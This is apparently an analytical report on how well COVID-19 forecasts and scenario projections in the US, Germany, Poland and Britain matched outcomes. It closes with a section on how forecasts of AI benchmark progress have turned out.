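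The scoring method probably explains much of the disagreement. Colonna and colleagues used a method for grading expert judgement that multiplies a calibration score by a score for narrow intervals. The calibration score can vary by several orders of magnitude and the other by a factor of about three, so calibration dominates. This favours a baseline with wide intervals, whereas the WIS penalises wide ones. The two groups also scored different weeks and states. The focus on four-week forecasts can't explain the result, since most models in the other evaluation improved relative to the baseline at that horizon. The two evaluations disagree on whether most modellers beat a naive rule, but both found that overconfidence was widespread and that the hub's ensemble did well.

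### Rising and falling waves

Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Averages over 79 weeks hide this pattern, but Cramer and colleagues found it when they looked separately at four waves. The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 80 per cent of the outcomes in some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95 per cent, but only because they were very wide.

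The baseline forecast repeats last week's number. If weekly deaths run 100, 150, 225, 150, 100, it is too low by 50 and then 75 on the way up, and too high by 75 and then 50 on the way down. Most models do better because they extrapolate the recent trend, but their forecasts reflect a change in trend only after it appears in the data.

Reasonable caution has a similar effect. A forecaster who knows that a steep rise could end in any week will centre the forecast below a straight continuation of the curve. The forecast will then be too low every week until the peak. Suppose deaths are equally likely to rise to 300 or fall to 100, and the forecaster centres the forecast on 200. An evaluator who later looks only at the weeks when deaths rose will find that the forecasts were all too low, even though the forecaster had the probabilities right.

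Cramer and colleagues warn that evaluating forecasts only at turning points may reward models that constantly predict dramatic change, because it leaves out the weeks when the predicted change didn't happen. The errors during waves show when forecasts were least useful, but they are weaker evidence that the modellers could have done better with what they knew.

### Cases

Forecasts of reported cases did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (2024). The forecasts were made between July 2020 and December 2021, mostly for individual counties. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the country as a whole. No team's 50 per cent intervals contained more than 36 per cent of the outcomes at any geographical scale.

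During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 per cent prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases less than 50 per cent of the time. The models often predicted an increase in these periods, but a slower one than occurred. Forecasts of a clear increase were most common for weeks when cases were peaking, so the warnings tended to come late.

The CDC knew about the problem because it was scoring the forecasts as the outcomes came in. It stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 after repeated periods of low coverage. The last set it posted, early in the Omicron wave, had the worst WIS of the period. In most places, reported cases fell outside the 95 per cent interval even one week ahead.

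The withdrawn ensemble was a good forecast by the usual test of skill, since it beat the baseline on average and at least matched it in every state. But during the surges, officials who read its 95 per cent intervals as near-certain ranges would have been wrong more than half the time, and the comparison with the baseline doesn't show that.

One entry, LNQ-ens1, scored better than the hub's ensemble on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team chose by hand each week. The team submitted forecasts for only about two thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Relative WIS doesn't measure how a team would have done in the hardest weeks if it skipped them.

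Deaths were easier to forecast than cases, mainly because people who die of COVID-19 have usually appeared in the case counts some time earlier. Of the 28 models of deaths, 24 used case data. Lopez and colleagues point out that French forecasts of hospital admissions, which also did well, generally used local case reports too. Forecasters of cases have no comparable early signal. Many of the infections they are trying to predict have not happened yet, and depend on how people behave and which variants spread. Internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts only modestly, and studies of wastewater have had mixed results. The meaning of a reported case also changed as laboratory capacity shifted and people began testing at home.

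Deaths are predictable because they lag infections, but that lag also makes the forecasts less useful. By the time an official sees a forecast of rising deaths, it is too late for new restrictions to prevent many of the infections that will cause them.

### An evaluation planned in advance

The American hub recorded forecasts before the outcomes were known, but evaluators still had to choose which models, weeks and scores to use. Different choices led to opposite conclusions about whether forecasts beat the baseline. For *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) made most of these choices beforehand. They deposited a protocol in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Thirteen teams then forecast cases and deaths in the two countries for ten weeks, until 19 December.

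The protocol set the period, the quantities to forecast and the forecast horizons, which ran from one to four weeks. It named the WIS as the main score and a no-change forecast as the baseline, and specified which of two sources of outcome data would take priority. The organisers planned to combine the forecasts in several ways and committed to the median as their main ensemble. A missing forecast would receive the worst score that any other team got for the same question, so that no team could gain by skipping a week that looked difficult.

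Bracher and colleagues focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, which meant 5 and 12 days because of the submission schedule. Beyond that, case numbers depended too heavily on restrictions that governments had yet to announce. Most models assumed that existing restrictions would stay in place, so their output at three and four weeks was in effect a scenario projection. Teams could forecast deaths further ahead because deaths lag behind infections. The organisers still reported the three- and four-week forecasts in a supplement because the protocol had listed them.

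German cases levelled off in early November, after a partial lockdown and a change in testing, but many models and the ensemble kept predicting growth. Dividing the ensemble's published average WIS by the baseline's shows how much this error reduced the ensemble's accuracy.

| Weekly count | Ensemble WIS ÷ baseline WIS, one week ahead | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, Germany | 0.62 | 0.98 |
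| Cases, Poland | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Deaths, Germany | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Deaths, Poland | 0.54 | 0.55 |

For deaths, the ensemble roughly halved the baseline's error. For German cases two weeks ahead, it was hardly better than assuming no change.

Some individual models beat the ensemble. For German cases one week ahead, a model from research centres in Frankfurt and Jülich had an average WIS of 5,709, against 8,094 for the ensemble. A median forecast is wrong when most of its members make the same mistake, and this model had adjusted to the flatter curve more quickly than most. Chance probably also played a part. Ten weeks give only about ten outcomes for each question, so the best of a dozen models may have come first partly by luck. The American evaluation covered 79 weeks and 50 states, which gave luck more room to even out. Bracher and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary.

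One of the more successful entries averaged predictions that experts and laypeople submitted through a web app. It did well just after the trend changed, perhaps because people could account for a lockdown before its effects appeared in the data.

The protocol stopped the organisers from reporting whichever of their three ensembles did best on each question, which would have made the case for ensembles look stronger than it was. One week ahead, the median ensemble was the best of the three for German cases, and the plain average was best for Polish cases. For German deaths, an ensemble that gave more weight to recently successful models scored 114 against the median's 135.

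Pre-registration left the organisers some discretion. They disclosed that they added two more baselines later, when they saw the need for a simple but less naive comparison, and that they could exclude implausible forecasts from the ensemble. Including those forecasts afterwards made little difference.

The protocol could not keep the data stable either. On 24 November the Polish authorities added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to their records, and on 14 December the main source stopped publishing daily figures, so the organisers had to take the last week's data from national authorities. The ten weeks were also unusual in ways no protocol could correct. German cases were flat for about half of the period, which improved the scores of a baseline that always predicts a plateau.

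### Which models to combine

Later evaluations have tested whether an ensemble improves when its organisers favour the better models. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) covers the CDC's forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. The table uses the paper's figures to compare the plain median ensemble with a no-change baseline.

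| Season | National: WIS ÷ baseline WIS | National: 95% coverage | States: WIS ÷ baseline WIS | States: 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.70 | 81% | 0.73 | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 0.74 | 91% | 0.74 | 92% |
| 2024–25 | 0.56 | 92% | 0.60 | 91% |

The ensemble beat the no-change baseline in every season, although its prediction intervals were always somewhat too narrow. Its advantage was largest in 2024–25, but the baseline was easier to beat that season because there were several peaks and rapid changes.

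Frutos and colleagues then built six other ensembles that weighted each model by its performance over the previous two, four or six weeks. At least one of them beat the plain median in every season, but not consistently the same one. A weighted median based on six weeks of results did better than the plain median in the first two seasons and worse in the third. In the national forecasts for 2022–23, the weighted averages had 2.3 to 3.6 times the error of the plain median and also did worse than the baseline. An organiser would have had little basis for choosing a method before the season, and Frutos and colleagues suggest staying with the plain median for now.

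Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, reached a similar conclusion using COVID-19 forecasts from five European countries. They scored many possible ensembles of the available models over up to 52 weekly forecast dates. Larger ensembles performed better and more consistently, with most of the gain achieved by about four models. Neither selecting the models with the best recent scores nor mixing different types of model clearly helped.

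A model's past scores may be a poor guide to its future accuracy because different models suit different phases of an epidemic. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) tested 14 models on 324 simulated outbreaks and found that each model's accuracy depended on how fast the disease was spreading at the time. Weighting models by past scores may therefore favour a model that did best during the rise when the epidemic is reaching its peak and that model may be less accurate.

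Australia's official COVID-19 ensemble combined only about three models on average. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (2026), it performed worst in the first Omicron wave, which was also when all four contributing teams took part, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the fourth model had helped.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes software that writes and tests forecasting models, and reports that 14 strategies outperformed the American hub's official ensemble for COVID-19 hospital admissions. The comparison covered 52 jurisdictions and four time spans but only three forecast dates, so the results are far from independent. It was also retrospective, and Bracher and colleagues warn that some benefit of hindsight remains even when researchers try to exclude it.

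A prospective test is more convincing, but it can also cover too short a period. In *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026), forecasters fixed their models and settings, then predicted combined hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus for weeks between 28 February and 13 June 2026. Three weeks ahead, a single model of the combined total had an average error of 33 admissions, compared with 64 for the sum of separate forecasts for each disease. Four weeks ahead, the errors were 22 and 43. Forecasts are seldom more accurate further ahead, so the particular weeks tested probably had a large influence on the scores.

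## How accurate were epidemic scenarios months ahead?

Howerton and colleagues found that projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, the forecasting hub's sister project, had about half the error of a no-change baseline in weeks when their assumptions roughly held. But the projections missed most increases, their intervals were too narrow, and in half of the rounds an unforeseen variant ended the useful period early.

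The scenario hub released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the country and the states over the next 12 to 52 weeks. Health officials helped choose the questions, and every team worked from the same four scenarios. All rounds but the first used a two-by-two design. In Round 6, for example, the organisers crossed high and low vaccine uptake with high and low estimates of how easily the Delta variant spread. For every scenario, each team submitted 23 quantiles to a public repository, so evaluators could later score the projections as they would forecasts.

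Unlike the forecasting hub, the scenario hub combined models by averaging their probabilities. Suppose one model puts a large wave in January and another puts it in March. Averaging the predicted numbers would give a medium-sized wave in both months, which neither team expects, while averaging the probabilities gives an even chance of very high numbers in each month. Disagreement between models therefore counted as uncertainty about the future. From Round 4 the organisers also left out the highest and lowest probabilities before averaging, which narrowed the intervals somewhat.

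### Choosing which weeks to score

Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the real values fell between the scenarios' assumptions. The 14 rounds had two axes each, and 19 of the 28 axes could be compared with later data. Most of the other nine concerned either the immune escape of later variants or distancing measures, for which the evaluators found no sufficiently detailed record of compliance. The real value fell between the two assumptions on 14 of the 19 axes. The five failures all concerned vaccine uptake. In Round 7, more people were vaccinated than either assumption predicted, and in Round 16, fewer people took the booster than either predicted.

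The test was fairly lenient. Where a scenario specified uptake week by week, the evaluators counted the axis as a success if actual uptake fell between the two assumptions in at least half of the weeks. Round 3 passed with 14 of 26 weeks, but only 4 of the 16 weeks before Delta became dominant met this criterion. For the variants' transmissibility, the evaluators used estimates from later studies, and one study's estimate for Delta was above the hub's range.

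They then excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant accounted for more than half of infections nationally. Such variants invalidated the assumptions in 7 of the 14 rounds, arriving an average of 22 weeks into the projection period, with a median of 16. Officials had less time than that to use the projections, because the hub took about five weeks to publish results after agreeing on scenarios. The hub never released Round 10, because Omicron emerged first.

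After Omicron, the organisers included a hypothetical new variant in every round. The evaluators judged that the variants that later emerged were consistent with these scenarios, so they excluded no further weeks from the evaluation. They had no data on immune escape to check this judgement, so the scenarios from later rounds may seem to have stayed realistic for longer than they did.

Of the original 400 projection weeks, the evaluators excluded 79 because of variants and another 29 because the outcome data ended in March 2023. For each of the remaining 292 weeks, they selected the scenario whose assumptions came closest to reality, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them. These "plausible scenario-weeks" made up 31 per cent of all scenario-weeks. This figure is not a success rate, because selecting one scenario out of four leaves 25 per cent of the scenario-weeks even if no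 variant intervenes, and selecting two leaves 50 per cent.

### Scores in the selected weeks

| Weekly count | 95% coverage | WIS ÷ no-change baseline | WIS ÷ four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

About one outcome in five fell outside the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals, when only one in twenty should have. Individual models were far more overconfident, and their 95 per cent intervals typically contained only 40 to 42 per cent of outcomes. The ensemble was compared with the individual models once for each count in each round, 42 times in all. It ranked first in 19 of these comparisons and in the top three in 39. Averaging the models' probabilities probably helped because it widened intervals that were much too narrow.

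The ensemble beat the baseline on average, but its performance varied widely between rounds. For cases, the ratio of its error to the baseline's ranged from 0.14 in the best round to 3.33 in the worst. The baseline was also easy to beat because it repeats one forecast for the whole projection period, which could be a year. The ensemble consistently beat a second simple model that continued the recent trend, but Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a good comparator.

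The comparison with the forecasting hub gives each side some advantage. The forecasts had the advantage of newer data. For example, the evaluators would compare a projection made in early January for the first week of June with a forecast made in early May, when forecasters had four more months of data. An official planning in January could not have waited for that forecast. The scenario projections' larger error is therefore partly a result of making them months earlier.

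Other features of the comparison favour the scenarios. The evaluators used hindsight to pick the most realistic scenario. In the first four weeks of a round, the scenario teams might have had newer data than the forecasters. The forecasting hub had warned that its four-week forecasts of cases and hospital admissions were unreliable, so matching them is weak evidence that the scenarios were accurate.

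A better comparator would be an unconditional forecast made on the same day for the same distant week, but very few exist. The two teams that forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at 20 weeks as at one week, while models in the forecasting hub had about 1.8 times as much at four weeks as at one week. Together, these figures imply that the 20-week error is roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times the four-week error, a range that includes the scenario ensemble's ratio of 2.04 for deaths. Because the models and periods differ, this only weakly suggests that fixing the drivers by assumption did not make the projections of deaths more accurate.

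If the models were sound and the evaluators had chosen well, the selected scenarios should have scored best. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the better-scoring projections either used less realistic assumptions or covered weeks after a variant had invalidated them. Errors in the models and in the assumptions must sometimes have cancelled each other out, as they did in some of the old climate projections.

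Officials may care more about whether a wave is coming than about its exact size. Howerton and colleagues therefore classified each week as rising, flat or falling compared with two weeks earlier, setting the thresholds so that a third of the observations fell into each class. For cases, a rise meant an increase of more than 14 per cent. The ensemble's median and the four-week forecasts each matched the observed trend 43 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time, and predicting that the current trend would continue would have been right 34 per cent of the time.

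The median projection showed an increase for only 24 per cent of the increases that occurred, which is worse than random guessing. It was flat for most of the others, and it showed a decrease for 23 per cent of all increases. When it showed an increase, one occurred 45 per cent of the time.

Part of the problem is how the hub combined models. If three teams each expect a wave in a different month, two expect low numbers in any given month, so the median stays low throughout. Officials who looked at the 95th percentile instead would have anticipated 46 per cent of the increases, but only 38 per cent of the increases it projected occurred.

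### Delta and Omicron

The ensemble scored worst in Rounds 6 and 7, which covered the Delta wave. The organisers had bracketed how easily Delta spread in both rounds, and also vaccine uptake in Round 6, but the projections still got the timing and size of the wave wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the errors came from other drivers. Vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in its severity and in the time between successive infections, and people changed their behaviour during a lull in early summer.

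Round 13's projections also did poorly, although its assumptions about waning immunity agreed with later research. The teams were given the same average duration and minimum level of protection, but some models were very sensitive to exactly how protection declined to that minimum.

Howerton and colleagues nevertheless regard the Delta rounds as an important warning that cases would probably surge again. This is reasonable, because a hospital manager deciding whether to prepare for a surge can use a warning even if its date and size are wrong. But the researchers did not test how reliable such warnings were. That would require counting false alarms too, and in Round 4 the ensemble had projected an Alpha wave that was larger and longer than the real one.

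The first Omicron rounds went much better. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's *A Note on Scenario Modeling Hub Round 14* (2022) reproduces an early warning, published by the hub's scientists on 22 December 2021, that a very large wave of cases was imminent. The scientists were much less sure about hospital admissions, which they thought might peak at half the level of the Delta wave or at twice the highest level yet seen. When they released Round 11 on 4 January, they said that only the two low-severity scenarios were still plausible. Across those two, projected admissions up to 12 March ranged from 409,000 to 2.38 million.

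The scenarios in rounds 11 and 12 bracketed the real values on every axis, and their projections followed the weekly course of the epidemic closely for three months. These were the only rounds, apart from those cut short by a variant, in which the scenario ensemble beat the four-week forecasts of cases and admissions. The modellers had early data from South Africa, and Omicron infected so many people with existing immunity that differences in immunity between places mattered less. Behaviour was also fairly stable.

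This success is less impressive for two reasons. The four-week case forecasts were very poor during Omicron, so they were easier to beat. The hub also published Round 12 on 26 January, when the weeks in which it projected national admissions to peak had already begun or passed, so that round mostly tested how well the models could project the decline.

The last three rounds also scored well. The ensemble anticipated later waves and their approximate size, but was less accurate about their timing. Rounds 14 and 15 informed the decision in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. In Round 14, the hub estimated that a broad booster campaign would prevent 348,000 hospital admissions over 50 weeks compared with a restricted one, if no new variant arrived. The 95 per cent interval ran from 64,000 more admissions to 759,000 fewer. Nobody can check this estimate against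 outcomes, because only one of the two campaigns took place.

### Scenarios behind British restrictions

In Britain, scenarios informed decisions about lockdowns. Academic groups submitted them to SPI-M-O, the government's pandemic modelling group, which reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The best-known scenarios are in Report 9, which Imperial College London published in March 2020, shortly before the first lockdown. Report 9 compared an uncontrolled epidemic with epidemics under various restrictions.

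Nobody could check the uncontrolled scenario once the government had imposed restrictions. The same problem affects *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK*, which projected about 201,000 deaths in 2020 without any control and 39,000 if the spring lockdown continued. The government eased the lockdown that summer, so neither condition held for the rest of the year.

Evaluators can still check the inputs. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, estimated in retrospect that the epidemic had doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020, which he said was within the range explored in Report 9. This modestly supports the report, but it comes from one of its authors and doesn't test the projected deaths. Across his estimated range of doubling times, growth over 30 days varies about twofold.

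England left its third lockdown in steps during 2021, and before each decision SPI-M-O received projections from three main groups. Modellers at the University of Warwick compared their own projections with later hospital data in *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022), which plots the data over figures from six of their "roadmap" documents.

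| Document (2021) | Main errors in the assumptions | Actual hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | No Delta variant; vaccination too fast; vaccines too weak; too much social mixing | Within the wide 95% intervals in late 2021 |
| 29 March | No Delta; too much mixing | Within the intervals until late August |
| 4 May | No growth of Delta; too much mixing | Above the median, mostly within the interval until September |
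| 8 June | Vaccines too weak in the default scenario; too much mixing | Below the default scenario, within the interval of the optimistic one until September |
| 6 July | Sudden changes in mixing during June and July left out | Mostly within the combined range of seven scenarios |
| 12 October | Behaviour in preceding months slightly misjudged; no Omicron | Autumn rise and Omicron wave both missed |

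Several of the closer matches depended on errors that offset each other. In March the modellers expected people to resume normal life faster than they did, which pushed the projections up. Leaving out Delta, which was about 67 per cent more transmissible than Alpha, pushed them down. In the projections that assumed a modest seasonal effect, the median followed hospital admissions very closely until the peak in July.

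Small errors in the inputs could also have large effects. Keeling and colleagues note that raising a vaccine's effectiveness against death from 98 to 99 per cent halves the projected deaths among vaccinated people. Nobody foresaw that the health service's contact-tracing app would send out so many isolation alerts in July 2021 that infections would fall rapidly.

Keeling and colleagues conclude that the documents served their purpose, because the data generally overlapped with the 95 per cent intervals. But they were judging their own model, and they sometimes had a choice of scenarios. UnHerd (2024) reported a much harsher study, which criticised SAGE's projections because the outcome in the summer of 2021 was less than a tenth of the upper bound. Neither test is very informative, because a wide interval will contain most outcomes and its upper end will be far from most of them.

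The weighted interval score (WIS) would be a better test, but Keeling and colleagues decided against a rigorous statistical comparison because projections can't account for unknowable changes in behaviour, treatment and variants. The American hub's projections had the same limitation, but Howerton and colleagues scored them after selecting the weeks in which the assumptions roughly held.

That summer, the government postponed the last step of reopening from 21 June to 19 July. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* reported that opening on 21 June would have caused a large third wave and that a month's delay would substantially reduce it. Hospital data for the later opening can show whether a model was broadly right about what happened in England, but not how many admissions the delay prevented.

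### Were the Omicron scenarios forecasts?

In mid-December 2021, Omicron infections in England were doubling about every two days, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021). England had just introduced mild restrictions known as Plan B. SPI-M-O's statement of 15 December gave scenarios in which daily deaths under Plan B peaked at 600 to 6,000. Many readers took this as a forecast and expected ministers to impose a new lockdown.

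In *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, the Spectator journalist Fraser Nelson recounts asking Graham Medley, who chaired SPI-M-O, why there was no scenario in which Omicron was mild and hospitals coped. Medley answered that the group generally modelled what it was asked to model, and that decision-makers were mostly interested in situations that required a decision. Nelson concluded that ministers might not be seeing the most likely outcome. He also cited JP Morgan's analysis of a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine study that had assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta. The bank found that with a milder virus, COVID-19 patients would occupy only a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier.

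Nelson was right about that study, but other modellers had included milder scenarios. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) shows that the Warwick team ran its model with severity at 100, 50, 20 and 10 per cent of Delta's. Even at 20 per cent, and without further measures, modelled daily admissions in England peaked at 3,000 to 9,000. SPI-M-O also advised against relying on the precise numbers.

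Medley and five other modellers replied to their critics in The Spectator's *SPI-M modellers* (2021). They said nobody yet had the data to establish Omicron's severity, because many South African patients had some immunity from earlier infections and the British population was older. They had therefore produced a wide range of scenarios, some with a milder virus, and it was impossible to tell which were more likely. All of them showed a wave, ranging from smaller than the previous winter's to many times larger. They added that policymakers would rather have uncertain results immediately than wait weeks for better ones.

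The modellers replied that they had told the government about "the underlying uncertainty in these forecasts". This is a reasonable defence of the range, but it also shows why readers were confused. In *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, Freedman thought the critics had misunderstood the modelling, but that Medley's tweets had encouraged the confusion.

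### Why even the lowest scenario was too high

The wave was smaller than any of the scenarios projected. At a hearing in March 2022, published as the Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2022), the MP Aaron Bell put the peak at about 285 deaths a day, while UnHerd gives 202. Both figures are less than half the lowest in the scenarios.

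Bell also compared the projected 600,000 to 2 million daily infections with a peak of 212,000 cases. This is misleading because cases count only positive tests, and SAGE had warned that reported Omicron infections would be only a small proportion of the total.

The government kept Plan B and added little to it, so the scenarios' policy assumption was correct. The modellers' insistence that scenarios aren't predictions therefore doesn't explain the error in projected deaths, which must have come from the models or from their other assumptions about the virus, vaccines and behaviour.

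Medley told the committee that one critical issue was Omicron's generation time, the interval between one infection and the next. If infections double every d days and the generation time is T days, each infected person infects about

R = 2^(T/d)

others. With a doubling time of two days, a generation time of five days gives an R of 5.7, while one of three days gives only 2.8. In the simplest epidemic model, infections start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R of the susceptible population has been infected. That is 82 per cent in the first case and 65 per cent in the second. These generation times are only illustrative, but they show how modellers can match the observed growth exactly and still project too large a wave.

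People also became more cautious. Medley described a change in behaviour around 15 December on the scale of a lockdown. Neither model in the 19 December statement allowed for this, because the modellers did not try to predict how people would respond to the risk. *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 23 December 2021* (2021) lists changed behaviour and Plan B among the possible causes of an apparent slowdown. In early December, the modellers also could not know how quickly boosters would be rolled out or how well they would work.

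MPs' questions at the hearing suggested that Danish modellers had come closer. Camilla Holten-Møller, who led the Danish group, said its approach was very similar to the British one and that she found it difficult to explain the difference. She said her group had perhaps included more detail on behaviour, school closures and boosters. On 17 December the group had published scenarios for two levels of severity, one equal to Delta's and one half as high. On 6 January, while the wave was still under way, it plotted the observed epidemic against both and reported that the lower one was more likely, which gave Danish officials a reason to favour that scenario.

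### Should modellers say which scenario is likely?

Greg Clark, the committee's chair, argued that ministers have to judge how likely each scenario is before they can decide, and that if the experts won't do it, people who know less will. Medley replied that the modellers' guesses might be only slightly better than anyone else's, and that decision-makers would focus on whichever scenario the experts favoured and forget the others. The group had once said which outcome it expected, in September 2021, and had been wrong.

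Medley's concern is a good reason not to single out one scenario, but modellers could give rough probabilities for all of them. He accepted that, with more time, experts might have estimated probabilities for biological unknowns such as severity. Policy is harder to predict and behaviour is the hardest, but modellers can give a separate range for each policy, as SPI-M-O did for Plan B.

The range was also difficult to score because SPI-M-O never stated the probability that the peak would fall between 600 and 6,000 deaths. An evaluator therefore can't tell whether a result of 285 reflects poor calibration or an occasional miss that should be expected. The American hub took a simple step towards stating probabilities when it noted that only its low-severity scenarios remained plausible.

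Medley said in the same hearing that the worst outcome for him would be ministers asking why nobody had told them things could get so bad. Clark suspected that this concern produced an unconscious bias towards pessimism. The Omicron result is consistent with this, but one wave can't establish it, and in May 2021 the Warwick median was too low. Scoring a series of projections could show whether the errors tend in one direction.

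### What the Covid Inquiry concluded

A year after the dispute, Medley told Nelson in *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* that the modellers had made sure the people they dealt with understood the scenarios. But the public inquiry into the pandemic found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between forecasts and scenario modelling. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* quotes this finding in its coverage of the inquiry's second report, Hallett's *Core decision-making and political governance* (2025).

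Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat an expected outcome as a remote possibility. Oliver, who covered the Inquiry's hearings for openDemocracy, reports Medley's evidence that his group was clear by late February 2020 that the health service would be overwhelmed. The minutes of a SAGE meeting on 25 February recorded only that the service needed to plan for a reasonable worst case, so a minister reading them would not have learned that the modellers expected it to happen.

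According to Hello Rayo's *Response from all four UK governments was 'too little, too late'*, the Inquiry judged that all four governments had taken a risk by holding back during the Omicron wave, even though its outcome was mild. It counted 30,000 deaths between November 2021 and June 2022. Judging a decision made under uncertainty by the risk taken, and not just by the outcome, is defensible. By the same reasoning, the fact that the wave was smaller than projected doesn't settle whether the scenarios were useful.

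The Inquiry has itself been accused of treating a scenario as fact. It reported that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 could have saved 23,000 lives. Critics cited by GB News object that the figure comes from a scenario exercise that wasn't peer reviewed, and that such an exercise can't easily isolate the effect of moving the date by a week. Later data can't test the figure because the earlier lockdown, like the uncontrolled epidemic in Report 9, never happened.

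## How have dated forecasts of AI capabilities turned out?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI models would improve on benchmarks, which are sets of test problems used to compare models. In 2025, however, a group that followed the field closely was nearly right on most benchmarks. Forecasts of AI's effects outside these tests have overestimated some and underestimated others. This record covers far fewer outcomes than the record of epidemic forecasts. The American COVID-19 hub could compare forecasts with a new count from every state each week, whereas each AI forecasting contest has produced only a handful of results about capabilities.

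### Early benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022. The largest error was on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students, of which the best model at the time solved about 7 per cent. The forecasters' central prediction was 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1 per cent and the result was 67.5 per cent. Progress was slower than they predicted on a benchmark that tested whether image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

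The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, which Google announced in the last days of June. If the contest had closed a week earlier, the forecast would probably have looked too high. Benchmark scores often rise in jumps, so the size of a forecast's error can depend heavily on the date chosen.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran a much larger contest from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions). The contest had 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Participants discussed their forecasts over four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

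By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
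| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50 per cent every time.

This comparison is harsh on the superforecasters because it covers only questions on which progress was fast and because the four results were related. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But one general advance in language models could produce all four, so the chance might be as high as 2.3 per cent, the lowest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters may therefore have made one large misjudgement about language models rather than four separate ones.

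The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the domain experts' was 0.60 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off.

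Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individuals were, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule. The two rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description, and a forecast of no change would have done very badly on them.

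The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about catastrophe. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The two may still be related, because 38 questions, only some of them about AI, are a weak measure of anyone's skill. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts at 9 per cent.

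### A standing panel of experts

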